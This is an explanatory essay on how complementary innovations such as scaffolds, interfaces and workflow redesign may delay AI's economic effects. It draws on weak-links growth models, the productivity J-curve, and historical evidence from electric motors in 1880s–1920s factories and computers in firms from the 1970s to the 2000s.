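# Complementary innovation and the timing of AI's effects

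## What a complementary innovation is and why it could delay AI's effects

A complementary innovation is a new product, tool, skill or way of working that makes an existing technology more useful. For example, a charging network makes an electric car more valuable to people who live near a charger, even though the car itself is unchanged. Economists call anything that raises the value of something else a complement, and economic historians have used the idea to explain why the electric motor and the computer each took decades to raise output in the economies that adopted them.

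People make the same argument about when artificial intelligence (AI) will start to matter, in a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, once a model can do something, when that ability changes an industry (or becomes dangerous) depends on when somebody builds the complement that puts it to use, whether software, a product or a working routine. Improving the model in the meantime does little. In the weak form, complements are one influence among several, alongside the price of the technology, the state of the labour market and the next gain in capability.

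A forecaster needs to know which form is right. If the strong form holds, the forecaster needs to watch toolmakers and the firms that adopt their tools, and a system that looked harmless in testing could become harmful without any change to the model. If only the weak form holds, a new model may cause the effect by itself, and anyone counting on slow adoption will predict the wrong date.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) make a fairly strong version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. They attribute most of the gap between rapid progress in machine learning and slow productivity growth to lags, because AI's full effects have to wait for "waves of complementary innovations". Two technology executives, Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, take a similar view. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*,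 both think that how people use the models now limits AI's effects more than the models themselves do, though both executives' companies sell AI products. David and Wright (1999) support a weak version in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, which traces the jump in American factory productivity in the 1920s to electrification together with a labour market transformed by the end of mass European immigration.

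### General-purpose technologies

Both forms draw on the theory of general-purpose technologies, which improve for a long time, find uses across many sectors and prompt further inventions in each. The standard statement of this theory is Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They argue that such a technology opens up opportunities, but its users have to find the solutions. The electric motor, for example, cut energy costs, but it also let engineers design more efficient factories.

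They called the mechanism "innovational complementarities". When the core technology improves, research and development becomes more profitable in the industries that use it, because a program written for a fast chip can do more than one written for a slow chip. Each new use in turn enlarges the market for the core technology, which gives its makers more reason to improve it.

Two groups whose rewards depend on each other can easily both put off investing. Suppose a laboratory can spend 10 on a better model, which will earn it 6 if nobody builds on the improvement and 16 if a software firm does. The software firm can spend 10 on a new product, which will earn it 6 on the present model and 16 on the better one. If both invest, each gains 6. If only one invests, it loses 4. Each is therefore right to wait for as long as it expects the other to wait, and a profitable pair of investments can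 be delayed for years. A contract between the two would solve the problem, but it is hard to write because the laboratory seldom knows which of many possible uses will work, and the firm seldom knows what the next model will do. A firm that finds a good use also keeps only part of the gain, since its rivals can copy the idea.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not tell us when its effects will arrive. Predicting that requires knowing which complementary innovations are missing and how long they take to build. David and Wright reviewed a list of general-purpose technologies that ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet and included the factory system, and they worried that the concept was "getting out of hand". AI's place on such a list is still provisional. Chad Syverson, in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, calls it "plausibly the newest" general-purpose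 technology, and Sytsma (2025) says in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that it could eventually meet the criteria.

### The later of two dates

Let V be the value people get from a technology with capability A and complements C. A and C are complements when more of one raises the marginal value of the other (∂²V/∂A∂C > 0). In the extreme case, V = min(A, C), so any surplus of one over the other adds no value.

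In that extreme case, the effect arrives at max(t_A, t_C), the later of the date t_A when the capability becomes good enough and the date t_C when the complement is ready. Suppose a model can draft a sound insurance assessment in year 1, but the insurer's approval process can't accept such drafts until year 5. The effect comes in year 5. It would still come in year 5 if the model appeared in year 4, but finishing the new approval process a year sooner would bring it forward by a year. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a paper by the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, presents a growth model with the same structure for a whole economy. In the model, each new generation of a general-purpose technology makes a difference only after enough compatible inputs exist, so a phase of slow or even falling output comes before the phase of growth.

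The formula applies whichever date is later. If the insurer had rebuilt its process first and the model had come in year 5, the model's arrival would have set the date. The strong form adds the empirical claim that the complement usually comes last.

That claim faces two difficulties. The first is that people often don't start on the complement until the capability exists. If the complement then takes L years, t_C = t_A + L, and a capability that arrives a year sooner has its effect a year sooner. In such a case, complements explain how long the wait is, but the wait still starts when the capability arrives.

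The other difficulty is that a better A can replace some of C. For example, a hospital might have 60 departments and an AI tool that is useless until it can read the records of all of them. Staff convert the records of ten departments a year, so the tool would come into use after six years. After two years, a better model appears that can read the records of 30 of the remaining 40 departments without conversion. Staff convert the last ten in a year, so the hospital can use the tool after three years. The staff worked at the same pace throughout, but the better model left them fewer records to convert.

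How far this replacement goes is the main point in dispute, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, have put numbers to it. They treat output as the product of many tasks, combined as

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ below one, which makes every task essential. If the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would only equal the output of the task that remained. They call such tasks weak links.

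Using American data, they then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken on a task that people still did in 1950. In the private business sector, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The growth therefore came mostly from moving machines on to new tasks rather than speeding them up on old ones. One weakness of the estimate is that the two economists identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

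In their projections, growth depends heavily on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. If automation follows the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) projects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Both sides accept that a missing link holds output back, but they disagree about how soon better AI models will supply that link themselves.

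### A job with five steps

Suppose a job has five steps of two hours each, and an AI tool does two of them four times faster. Those two steps now take one hour instead of four, so the whole job takes seven hours instead of ten. Even if the AI did those two steps instantly, the job would still take six hours. With the original AI, reorganising the other three steps so that each takes half as long would cut the job to four hours.

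| Arrangement | Hours per job | Jobs in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, old routine | 10 | 4.0 |
| AI four times faster on two steps | 7 | 5.7 |
| Infinitely fast AI on two steps | 6 | 6.7 |
| Other three steps halved, no AI | 7 | 5.7 |
| Original AI, other three steps halved | 4 | 10.0 |
| AI four times faster on all five steps | 2.5 | 16.0 |

The last column shows that reorganising the three steps adds 1.7 jobs a week without the AI and 4.3 with it, so the reorganisation and the AI are complements. The example is also a special case of the weak-links formula, which gives jobs per hour as one divided by the sum of the step times when σ is one half.

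The third and fifth rows support the strong form, since modest AI in a reorganised job beats perfect AI in an unreorganised one. The bottom row counts against it, since an AI that is no faster than the original but can do all five steps beats the reorganised job without any reorganisation. AI can improve by doing the same steps faster or by doing more of them, and the six-hour floor limits only the first kind of improvement.

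Charles Jones applies similar arithmetic to the whole economy. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the journal editor Timothy Taylor relays Jones's remark that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near that much more productive. Taylor adds that software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so even free software would give the economy only a limited boost. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise total output by 19 percent.

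Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link in a chain. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. But an attack also takes several steps, and a missing complement can delay the attacker.

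### Why measured productivity dips first

Redesigning jobs takes labor before it yields anything, and national accounts handle this badly. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and for one year it assigns ten of them to redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. But the firm has also produced a better routine and staff who know how to run it. Valued at cost, that asset is worth ten units, so true output never fell.

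The next year all 100 workers return to their usual work and output reaches 115. The statistician again counts 100 workers and attributes the whole gain, 28 percent over the year of the dip, to productivity. Part of that gain is a return on the earlier investment. If the firm had spent those ten units on a machine, the statistician would have recorded the machine as capital and attributed some of the extra output to it.

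Economists call spending of this kind intangible investment. It covers training and redesigned processes and organisation, and accountants mostly record it as a cost rather than an asset. In Sytsma's example, $100 million that a company spends on a factory counts as investment, but much of the same sum spent on a proprietary AI model, new processes and retraining counts as an operating cost.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the resulting pattern after its shape: statisticians first understate productivity growth and later overstate it. For a single type of capital their formula reads

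true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K).

Here λ/z is the value a firm creates, including hidden assets, for each dollar of recorded investment. The second term is recorded investment as a share of output. The third is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. Suppose each recorded dollar creates three dollars of value, recorded investment in the new technology is 2 percent of output, and that investment grows by 30 percent a year while the capital stock grows by 10 percent. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the capital stock still grows by 10 percent, measured productivity growth is too high by 0.2 points. When the two growth rates are equal, the error is zero, even if the firm is still making unrecorded investments.

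The estimate of λ/z comes from stock prices, on the assumption that investors pay for trained staff and good routines even though the balance sheet omits them. Market power or investor enthusiasm can also raise a share price, so the estimate may include hidden assets that don't exist.

The J-curve weakens one common argument against AI, that productivity figures would already show its effect if it had one. Syverson, in his Economic Innovation Group essay, notes that with earlier technologies the figures could understate productivity for well over a decade. But the figures would also stay flat if the technology's promise were unfounded, a rival explanation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Telling the two apart requires checking inside the firm whether the ten workers are redesigning anything, and whether output rises when they have finished.

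### Scaffolds, interfaces and workflow redesign

For AI, the complements that matter most come in three kinds, which differ in who builds them and how long the building takes.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it take actions in a loop. A model without a scaffold is called a bare model. It responds to a plain prompt with text and has few or no tools. An agent is a model in a scaffold that carries out a task over many steps. A few programmers can write a scaffold, and anyone with a copy can then use it.

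An interface is the part of a product through which a person uses a model, such as a chat window or a button in a word processor. It may change how many people use the model without changing what the model can do.

Workflow redesign means changing who does which step of a job, and in what order, in response to a new tool. The halved steps in the five-step job are an example. Every organisation has to do this for itself, with its own staff and rules, and most of the intangible investment behind the J-curve goes into this redesign.

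The division of work between a model and its complements changes over time. When a laboratory trains a model to plan its own work, the scaffold no longer needs detailed instructions for planning. As in the hospital's case, the better model makes part of the complement unnecessary.

A capability overhang is capability that a model already has but that existing products and practices do not yet use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it by the value that people and businesses capture, which is harder to measure. Among subscribers on the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. Among active users of OpenAI's enterprise product, 19 percent have never tried data analysis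 and 12 percent have never tried search.

Those numbers may not measure unused capability. They are counts of the text a model generates while reasoning, which measures effort rather than benefit, and a subscriber who wants recipes needs little of it. OpenAI itself calls the comparison an imperfect proxy. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* observes that the company's warning is also advertising, and that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), says that talk of a gap looks like a way to avoid admitting that the product does not clearly fit what customers want. If the critics are right, some of the apparent overhang is missing capability, because people don't use the tool when it isn't reliable enough for their work.

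Choosing between the strong and the weak form in a particular case depends on whether the capability already existed, what people built around it, and whether the effect followed that work or the next gain in capability. AI companies often release a new model and a new product on the same day, and dates alone then do little to show which one caused the effect. Separating the two requires comparing the same model in two different scaffolds, or two models in the same scaffold.

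## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s–1920s

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not start growing rapidly until after the First World War. Economists who study general-purpose technologies treat this gap as the standard example of a technology whose benefits were delayed until complementary innovations arrived, and writers on AI now cite it too. Later accounts rely heavily on Devine's (1983) *From Shafts to Wires* for the engineering. Devine used the period's trade journals and engineering lectures to study how factories carried power from an engine to a machine, and how production changed when the method did.

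### How a steam factory moved power

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. The engine turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings. Other belts connected each line shaft to shorter countershafts, and a last set ran from those down to the machines. To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that moved its belt from a free-spinning pulley to one that drove the machine.

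Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts that drove them, regardless of the order of the work. Factories had several floors to keep every machine close to the engine, and heavy structures to bear the machines and shafting. Fire could spread through the holes cut in the floors for belts, so some owners enclosed the belts in expensive towers. The entire shafting system turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and estimates of the power it absorbed ranged from a third to three quarters of the engine's output. A broken line shaft stopped a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Workers also had to tighten the belts and refill the oil drippers above the shafts, and a large plant had thousands of drippers.

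### Three ways to use a motor

Frank Sprague, a former employee of Thomas Edison, introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. Manufacturers mostly used such motors to turn the shafts they already had. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, power came over wires from a dam upriver, and one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. The mill no longer needed its own steam engines, but its layout, flow of materials and risk of a general stoppage were the same as before. In 1891, electricity was usually no cheaper than steam for plants that used a lot of power.

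The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, ran 43 motors this way in the early 1890s. A manager could shut down one department and keep the rest running, and a broken shaft stopped only the machines attached to it. Because the short shafts could point in any direction, related machines could share a workshop, and buildings could take new shapes. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Connecticut had six wings at right angles to the main building, and driving the machines in them from a single shaft would have been very awkward. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance because their buildings had fewer holes in the walls and floors.

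Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that a part moved from one operation to the next without doubling back. The roof no longer had to carry shafting, so factory buildings could be lighter and were increasingly built with a single storey. Overhead cranes could run anywhere under the cleared ceiling, and workers could take portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling it to a machine. A breakdown stopped only one machine. The United States Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area.

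Energy savings had little to do with these gains. Fuel for generating electricity made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a plant at the top of that range that saved a quarter of its coal cut its total costs by less than 1 percent. But in 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from firms that were pleased with their motors, so the average gain was probably smaller.

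### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long the gains took to appear. In the last two columns, 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of machine-driving capacity | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

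By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factories' driving capacity, yet output per unit of capital was 30 percent lower than in 1899. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72 percent and output per unit of capital by 52 percent. David and Wright report that total factor productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

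The surge was also broad. Of 14 industry groups, 13 improved faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the 1910s. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, whereas it had risen in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Gains in nearly every industry at once are what one would expect from a general-purpose technology.

Nobody at the time counted how many factories used unit drive. Devine infers that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War, partly because engineers were still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. Horsepower figures support this. Machines seldom all worked hard at once, so a group-drive motor could be sized for their average load, while each unit-drive motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. Total motor capacity was therefore often five to seven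 times as large with unit drive. Between 1919 and 1929, power capacity per unit of capital rose by more than a third, after barely changing for thirty years. This is good indirect evidence, but the link between unit drive and the surge is still inferred.

### Why it took so long

David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, used the electric motor to argue that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. David and Wright later explained the causes of the delay more fully, the most important being that the old factories still worked.

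Suppose an old steam mill costs 90 cents per unit of output to run. A new electric factory would cost 75 cents to run, with the saving mostly in wages, plus 20 cents to pay for the building and machines. Someone building a first factory would choose electricity, because a new steam mill would cost $1.10 in all. But the owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so keeping it at 90 cents is better than replacing it at 95. Electricity therefore spread first to new plants and new industries, while many owners of old plants added motors to the existing shafts, which gave them little of the benefit.

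General investment conditions also mattered. Unit-drive machinery was on sale long before 1920, but firms could get its full benefit only by building new factories, and they built many in the 1920s.

Electricity prices were the other obstacle. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which meant buying a power plant as well as motors. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of that capacity. According to David and Wright, electrification gained real momentum from 1914–17, when utilities' rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation. Larger power stations and wider networks made power cheaper to produce. David and Wright also attribute the change to utilities largely escaping regulation by town governments, which made it easier for holding companies to raise money and run regional networks.

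The dates fit this account. According to a Cato Institute history of utility regulation, Wisconsin and New York created powerful state commissions in 1907, and 27 more states passed similar laws by 1914. The effect on prices is much less clear. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* describes a 1978 study by the economist Gregg Jarrell, who found that in states that regulated early, electricity rates then fell more slowly than in other states. The early states had lower rates to begin with, so they may have had less room for cuts. Still, if state commissions had made power cheap, one would expect rates to have fallen faster in those states, so better generating technology looks like the safer explanation.

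### Wages, immigration and the British comparison

David and Wright's explanation combines electricity with changes in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this migration, and Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than they had been ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often.

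Higher wages would have sped up electrification even without new inventions. In the mill example, a 60 percent rise in wages lifts the running cost of the old mill from 90 cents to $1.20. The cost of the electric factory, including construction, rises from 95 cents to about $1.18, so the owner now rebuilds. Electrification also gave employers a reason to pay for reliable, long-serving staff, because a stoppage in a tightly connected electric plant was costly. David and Wright found that industries with the fastest growth in output per unit of capital also tended to have the fastest growth in output per hour. If firms had merely been replacing expensive workers with machines, the two should have moved in opposite directions.

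Britain offers a partial test because it had the same motors and a similar jump in real wages but got cheap power later. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6 percent a year before the First World War and by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, with faster growth after 1929 than before. Capital per unit of output also fell in every group of industries between 1924 and 1937. The timing of these gains therefore followed the supply of cheap power.

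Productivity in British factories never grew at close to the 5 percent a year that American factories reached in the 1920s, even though by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute much of the difference to American firms' long experience of managing expensive labour and to American high schools, which were turning out large numbers of recruits who could follow written instructions and keep learning new routines. Britain's apprenticeship system was in decline and nothing had replaced it. British industry also lost export markets in the 1920s and suffered from an overvalued pound, which complicates the comparison. But the comparison does suggest that electrifying factories was not enough by itself to produce gains as large as America's.

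The case that electrification speeded up productivity growth is weaker when other countries are included. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) separated the long-run trend in output per worker from the business cycle in four countries. Trend growth speeded up in the United States, Britain and Japan as electricity spread, but not in Germany. German output per worker grew by 2.8 percent a year in 1925–38, barely faster than the 2.6 and 2.7 percent of its good periods before 1914. Ristuccia and Solomou attributed this to the damage of the war years, which German industry never made up. They were more sceptical in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), which added France. They concluded that electrical power brought no general boost to productivity and that the gains varied widely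 between countries.

Their 2002 paper also dates the American turning point earlier. After removing the business cycle, they find that trend growth in output per worker rose from 1906 to 1924 and then held at the higher rate. In 1906 electric motors supplied less than a quarter of factory driving power, and mass immigration continued for another eight years. Techniques like theirs can spread a sudden jump over the years around it, and David and Wright measured total factor productivity rather than output per worker. Even so, if the acceleration began in 1906, unit drive and the end of mass immigration would explain less of it.

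### How much of the surge was electricity?

David (1990) linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s to the growth of electric motor capacity. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, repeated the analysis with better data and more industries and found a much smaller role for electric motors.

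They first recalculated total factor productivity for 38 sectors to account for workers' rising education. Earlier estimates of productivity growth were too high because they largely missed the improvement in the quality of labour within each occupation. On the revised figures, productivity in the private economy grew by 1.63 percent a year in the 1920s. The electrical industries' own gains contributed 0.07 percentage points of this. The economists also found that manufacturing industries whose motor power per hour of labour grew faster saw a bigger improvement in productivity growth in the 1920s, though not in the 1930s. This relationship implied another 0.16 points, bringing electricity's total to 0.23 points, or 14 percent of the growth.

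That 14 percent is a share of all growth in the private economy, while David's half is a share of the change in growth within manufacturing, so the two are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses only manufacturing, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the 1.63 points, or about 1.2. The 0.16 points that electric motors contributed to other manufacturing industries is about an eighth of that. Bakker and colleagues also say that the motors explain less of the acceleration than earlier work had suggested.

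The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Industries that were improving for other reasons may have bought more motors because they were expanding, which would overstate electricity's effect. But the method counts only gains that rise with the amount of motor power installed. If two factories got the same benefit from the same new floor plan, but one had twice the motor power, the method would largely miss that benefit. This matters a good deal because the new floor plan is the complementary innovation in the electrification story. Bakker and colleagues ask readers to treat their estimates of these indirect effects with caution.

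Other changes in this period may also have raised factory productivity. Ford's moving assembly line reached full form just before the First World War and spread quickly in the 1920s, partly because Ford let others study it. David and Wright treat it as part of electrification, because wires suited it better than shafts as a way to deliver power. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, by Devine, mentions another possible cause, the rise of large firms under salaried managers, which the historian Alfred Chandler dated to the same years. In the early 1920s Ford bought mines, glassworks and shipping, and cut the time from ore in the ground to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Little of that saving can have come from removing line shafts. Bakker and colleagues attribute productivity growth mostly to an educated workforce, industrial research and stiff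 competition. They add that American manufacturers were much readier than European ones to scrap old machinery, so serviceable old plants held electrification back less in the United States than they would have elsewhere.

### Missing inventions and high prices

However much electricity contributed to the productivity surge of the 1920s, the surge came late partly because some of the necessary inventions and methods did not yet exist. Sprague's motors of 1885 were good enough to run a machine, but few people thought of using them that way. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding still had to explain that electricity could distribute power within a factory as well as deliver it there. The idea caught on fairly quickly, and by the time of Crocker's summary in 1901, some firms had already installed motors, rearranged their factories and seen the gains, about twenty years before the surge.

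Machine tools took longer to adapt to electric motors. In 1901 most still had pulleys because their makers had designed them for belts. Adding a motor to one sometimes did little to improve control. Better steel made new designs possible, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products. But that year the engineer F. B. Duncan still called for a "complete re-design" with motors alone in mind, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend. The strong form of the complements argument holds up well here, because the missing complement was a product that someone other than the motor maker had to develop.

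Factories at first relied on direct-current motors, which could run at different speeds but cost more, needed more attention and could throw sparks. Westinghouse began selling Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor in 1892. It was smaller, simpler and cheaper, but it ran well at only one speed, and a general-purpose lathe needs several. In the 1900s manufacturers avoided this problem by buying more specialised machines, each of which did one job at nearly constant speed. Devine could not establish whether the cheap motor encouraged the specialised machines or the reverse. The motor and the machines developed together, so it makes little sense here to ask whether the capability or the complement came last.

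Prices account for much of the rest, but several of those prices fell because of inventions. The steam turbine, which overtook the steam engine in power stations around 1917, made electricity cheaper to generate in larger stations, and alternating current carried it over long distances. Both improved electric power itself, rather than complementing the motor as a new floor plan did. They allowed factories that had put off electrifying because of the cost to go ahead. Small firms benefited most, because many of them had rented shaft power along with their floor space and could never have afforded a generator. Some utilities also supplied expertise that manufacturers lacked. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent them motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

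Britain's experience gives a rough idea of how much of the American delay went on invention and learning. By the late 1920s, British manufacturers could buy proven motors and copy factory designs that Americans had taken decades to work out, and once the grid arrived they caught up in little more than ten years. David and Wright see this as the usual advantage of a follower country. They also mention Japan, where factories switched to electricity after only a short period of steam power and kept pace with American ones from the mid-1920s. If old buildings and expensive power had caused the whole delay, a country starting late should have needed about as long as the United States did after its own power became cheap. Britain did take about that long, since American electrification sped up around 1914 and was nearly complete by 1929. The followers skipped the earlier period, from the 1880s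 to about 1914, when Americans were still learning what motors were useful for and how to generate cheap electricity to run them.

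## Computers in American firms, 1970s–2000s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had invested heavily in computers through the 1970s and 1980s. But the postwar boom ended in the early 1970s, and productivity growth dropped from 2.2 percent a year to 0.3 percent, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Economists called this mismatch the Solow paradox, and David compared the computer with the electric motor in reply.

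Productivity picked up a few years later. Output per hour of labour grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. The boom then faded, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) put growth from 2005 to 2016 at only 1.3 percent a year. Sytsma reports that most economists now credit the boom to the maturing of information technology.

The dates alone can't show that companies were slow to build complements. David and Wright made this point in 1999, during the boom, arguing that the history of the electric motor gave people a reason to be patient about computers but could not show that a productivity surge had to come, or when. Individual firms provide better evidence because they differed in how many computers they bought and in whether they reorganised their work.

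### Personal computers in unchanged offices

Managers tended to start with the uses of computers that needed the least reorganisation, much as factories had used motors to turn old line shafts. In the 1970s manufacturers sold word processors built for one job, such as producing contracts or insurance forms from stored text. Personal computers, which were more flexible and could run each new generation of software, drove these machines off the market in the mid-1980s. Staff used personal computers to make better-looking documents and slides, but according to David and Wright this did little to change how offices organised work. Many companies connected their personal computers to an existing mainframe, a large central computer, and used them as little more than screens and keyboards.

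David and Wright expected more from the equipment spreading in the late 1990s. Workers in shops, restaurants and factories were using hand-held devices to track goods. Networks were giving personal computers access to a company's central records, and the internet was making it easier to connect different companies' computers. A firm that installed such a network had to settle who owned and maintained the data, and this often led it to redesign the organisation too. The wait for this complementary redesign began only when the better equipment arrived, so faster progress in computing would have brought the redesign forward.

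### Returns over one year and over seven

If firms need years to reorganise around computers, the gains from buying them should be ordinary at first and larger later. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, tested this on 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as expected from any other investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Earlier research on 60 business units in the early 1980s had found no gain.

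In a draft of their paper, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) analysed about 600 firms. They calculated how much of each firm's output growth its labour and ordinary capital could not explain, then tested whether this unexplained growth was larger in firms whose stock of computers had grown faster. They repeated the calculation for growth over each period from one to seven years. The hardware data came from a market research company that interviewed managers at about 25,000 sites and assigned a market value to each machine.

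Computers cost these firms about 1 percent of the value of their output. If computers yielded the same return as other inputs, a 10 percent increase in computers would raise output by about 0.10 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's estimates, shown in the table, differ from this figure.

| Years over which growth is measured | Extra output from 10% more computers: basic estimate | Adjusted for year and industry | Adjusted for reverse causation |
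|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 0.01% | −0.04% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| 6 | 0.24% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| 7 | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The estimates in the first two columns rise as the growth period lengthens, except for a dip at three years that slow reorganisation does not easily explain. The estimates for longer periods are also less precise, because the number of observations falls from 3,936 for one-year growth to 488 for seven-year growth.

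The last column addresses the possibility that firms buy computers because business is already going well. Brynjolfsson and Hitt predicted each firm's computer purchases from things that should not depend on its current success, such as interest rates, the price of energy, and how far the firm had already moved from mainframes to networked personal computers, and then used only the predicted part of the purchases. The gains remain, but most of the rise over time disappears, since the one-year estimate is already twice the normal return. These estimates are very imprecise, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt call their predictors less than ideal. In another calculation, which treats labour differently, the gain climbs steadily from 0.09 to 0.44 percent. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that computers paid off well than that the payoff took years to build up.

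Errors in the data could also make the estimated effect of computers rise with the length of the period measured. When a survey misses some computers one year and finds them the next, the error can be as large as the real change over that year, which pulls the one-year estimate towards zero. Over seven years the real change is much larger, so the error matters less. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reply that if this were the whole explanation, the seven-year estimate would be the most accurate, and computers would still have earned far more than they cost.

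Part of that extra return probably came from spending that nobody had counted as computing, such as software and support staff. The research firm IDG estimated that these cost up to five times as much as the hardware over its lifetime. After allowing for this and for computers that the survey missed, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that a dollar spent on computing yielded $1.20 of output in the short run and $1.80 in the long run. They attribute much of the remaining gain to reorganisation. One wholesaler, for example, installed a computerised inventory system and then changed how it handled stock. Its productivity grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. It held less of each product but used the savings to carry more products, so its total stock hardly fell.

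### Firms that also reorganised

Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred reorganisation from the pattern of returns. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for it directly in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), using data on firms' work organisation, computers and staff. According to their 1999 working paper, the forms of organisation that mattered were broader jobs for front-line workers, more decisions made at lower levels, and more self-managing teams.

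Researchers tested in two ways whether computers and new ways of working, such as self-managing teams, were complements. If they were, a firm with such teams should buy more computers than a similar firm without them, and the gain in output from having both should exceed the sum of the gains from each alone. The results of both tests showed complementarity, and both also linked computers and the new ways of working to skilled staff. The published article adds new products and services to the list of complements.

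Neither result proves that reorganising made computers more valuable, because well-run firms may simply do both. Suppose that computers add 2 to a firm's output of 100 and reorganisation adds 3, whether or not the firm does the other. Suppose also that some firms have excellent managers, who add 5 by themselves, and that these are the firms that both buy computers and reorganise. An economist who can't observe the quality of management will see this:

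| Firm | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Computers only | 102 |
| Reorganisation only | 103 |
| Both | 110 |

The separate gains add up to 105, so the economist will wrongly attribute the extra 5 to combining computers with reorganisation, when all of it comes from the managers. The test of purchases has the same weakness, because good managers may both buy more computers and give their teams more freedom.

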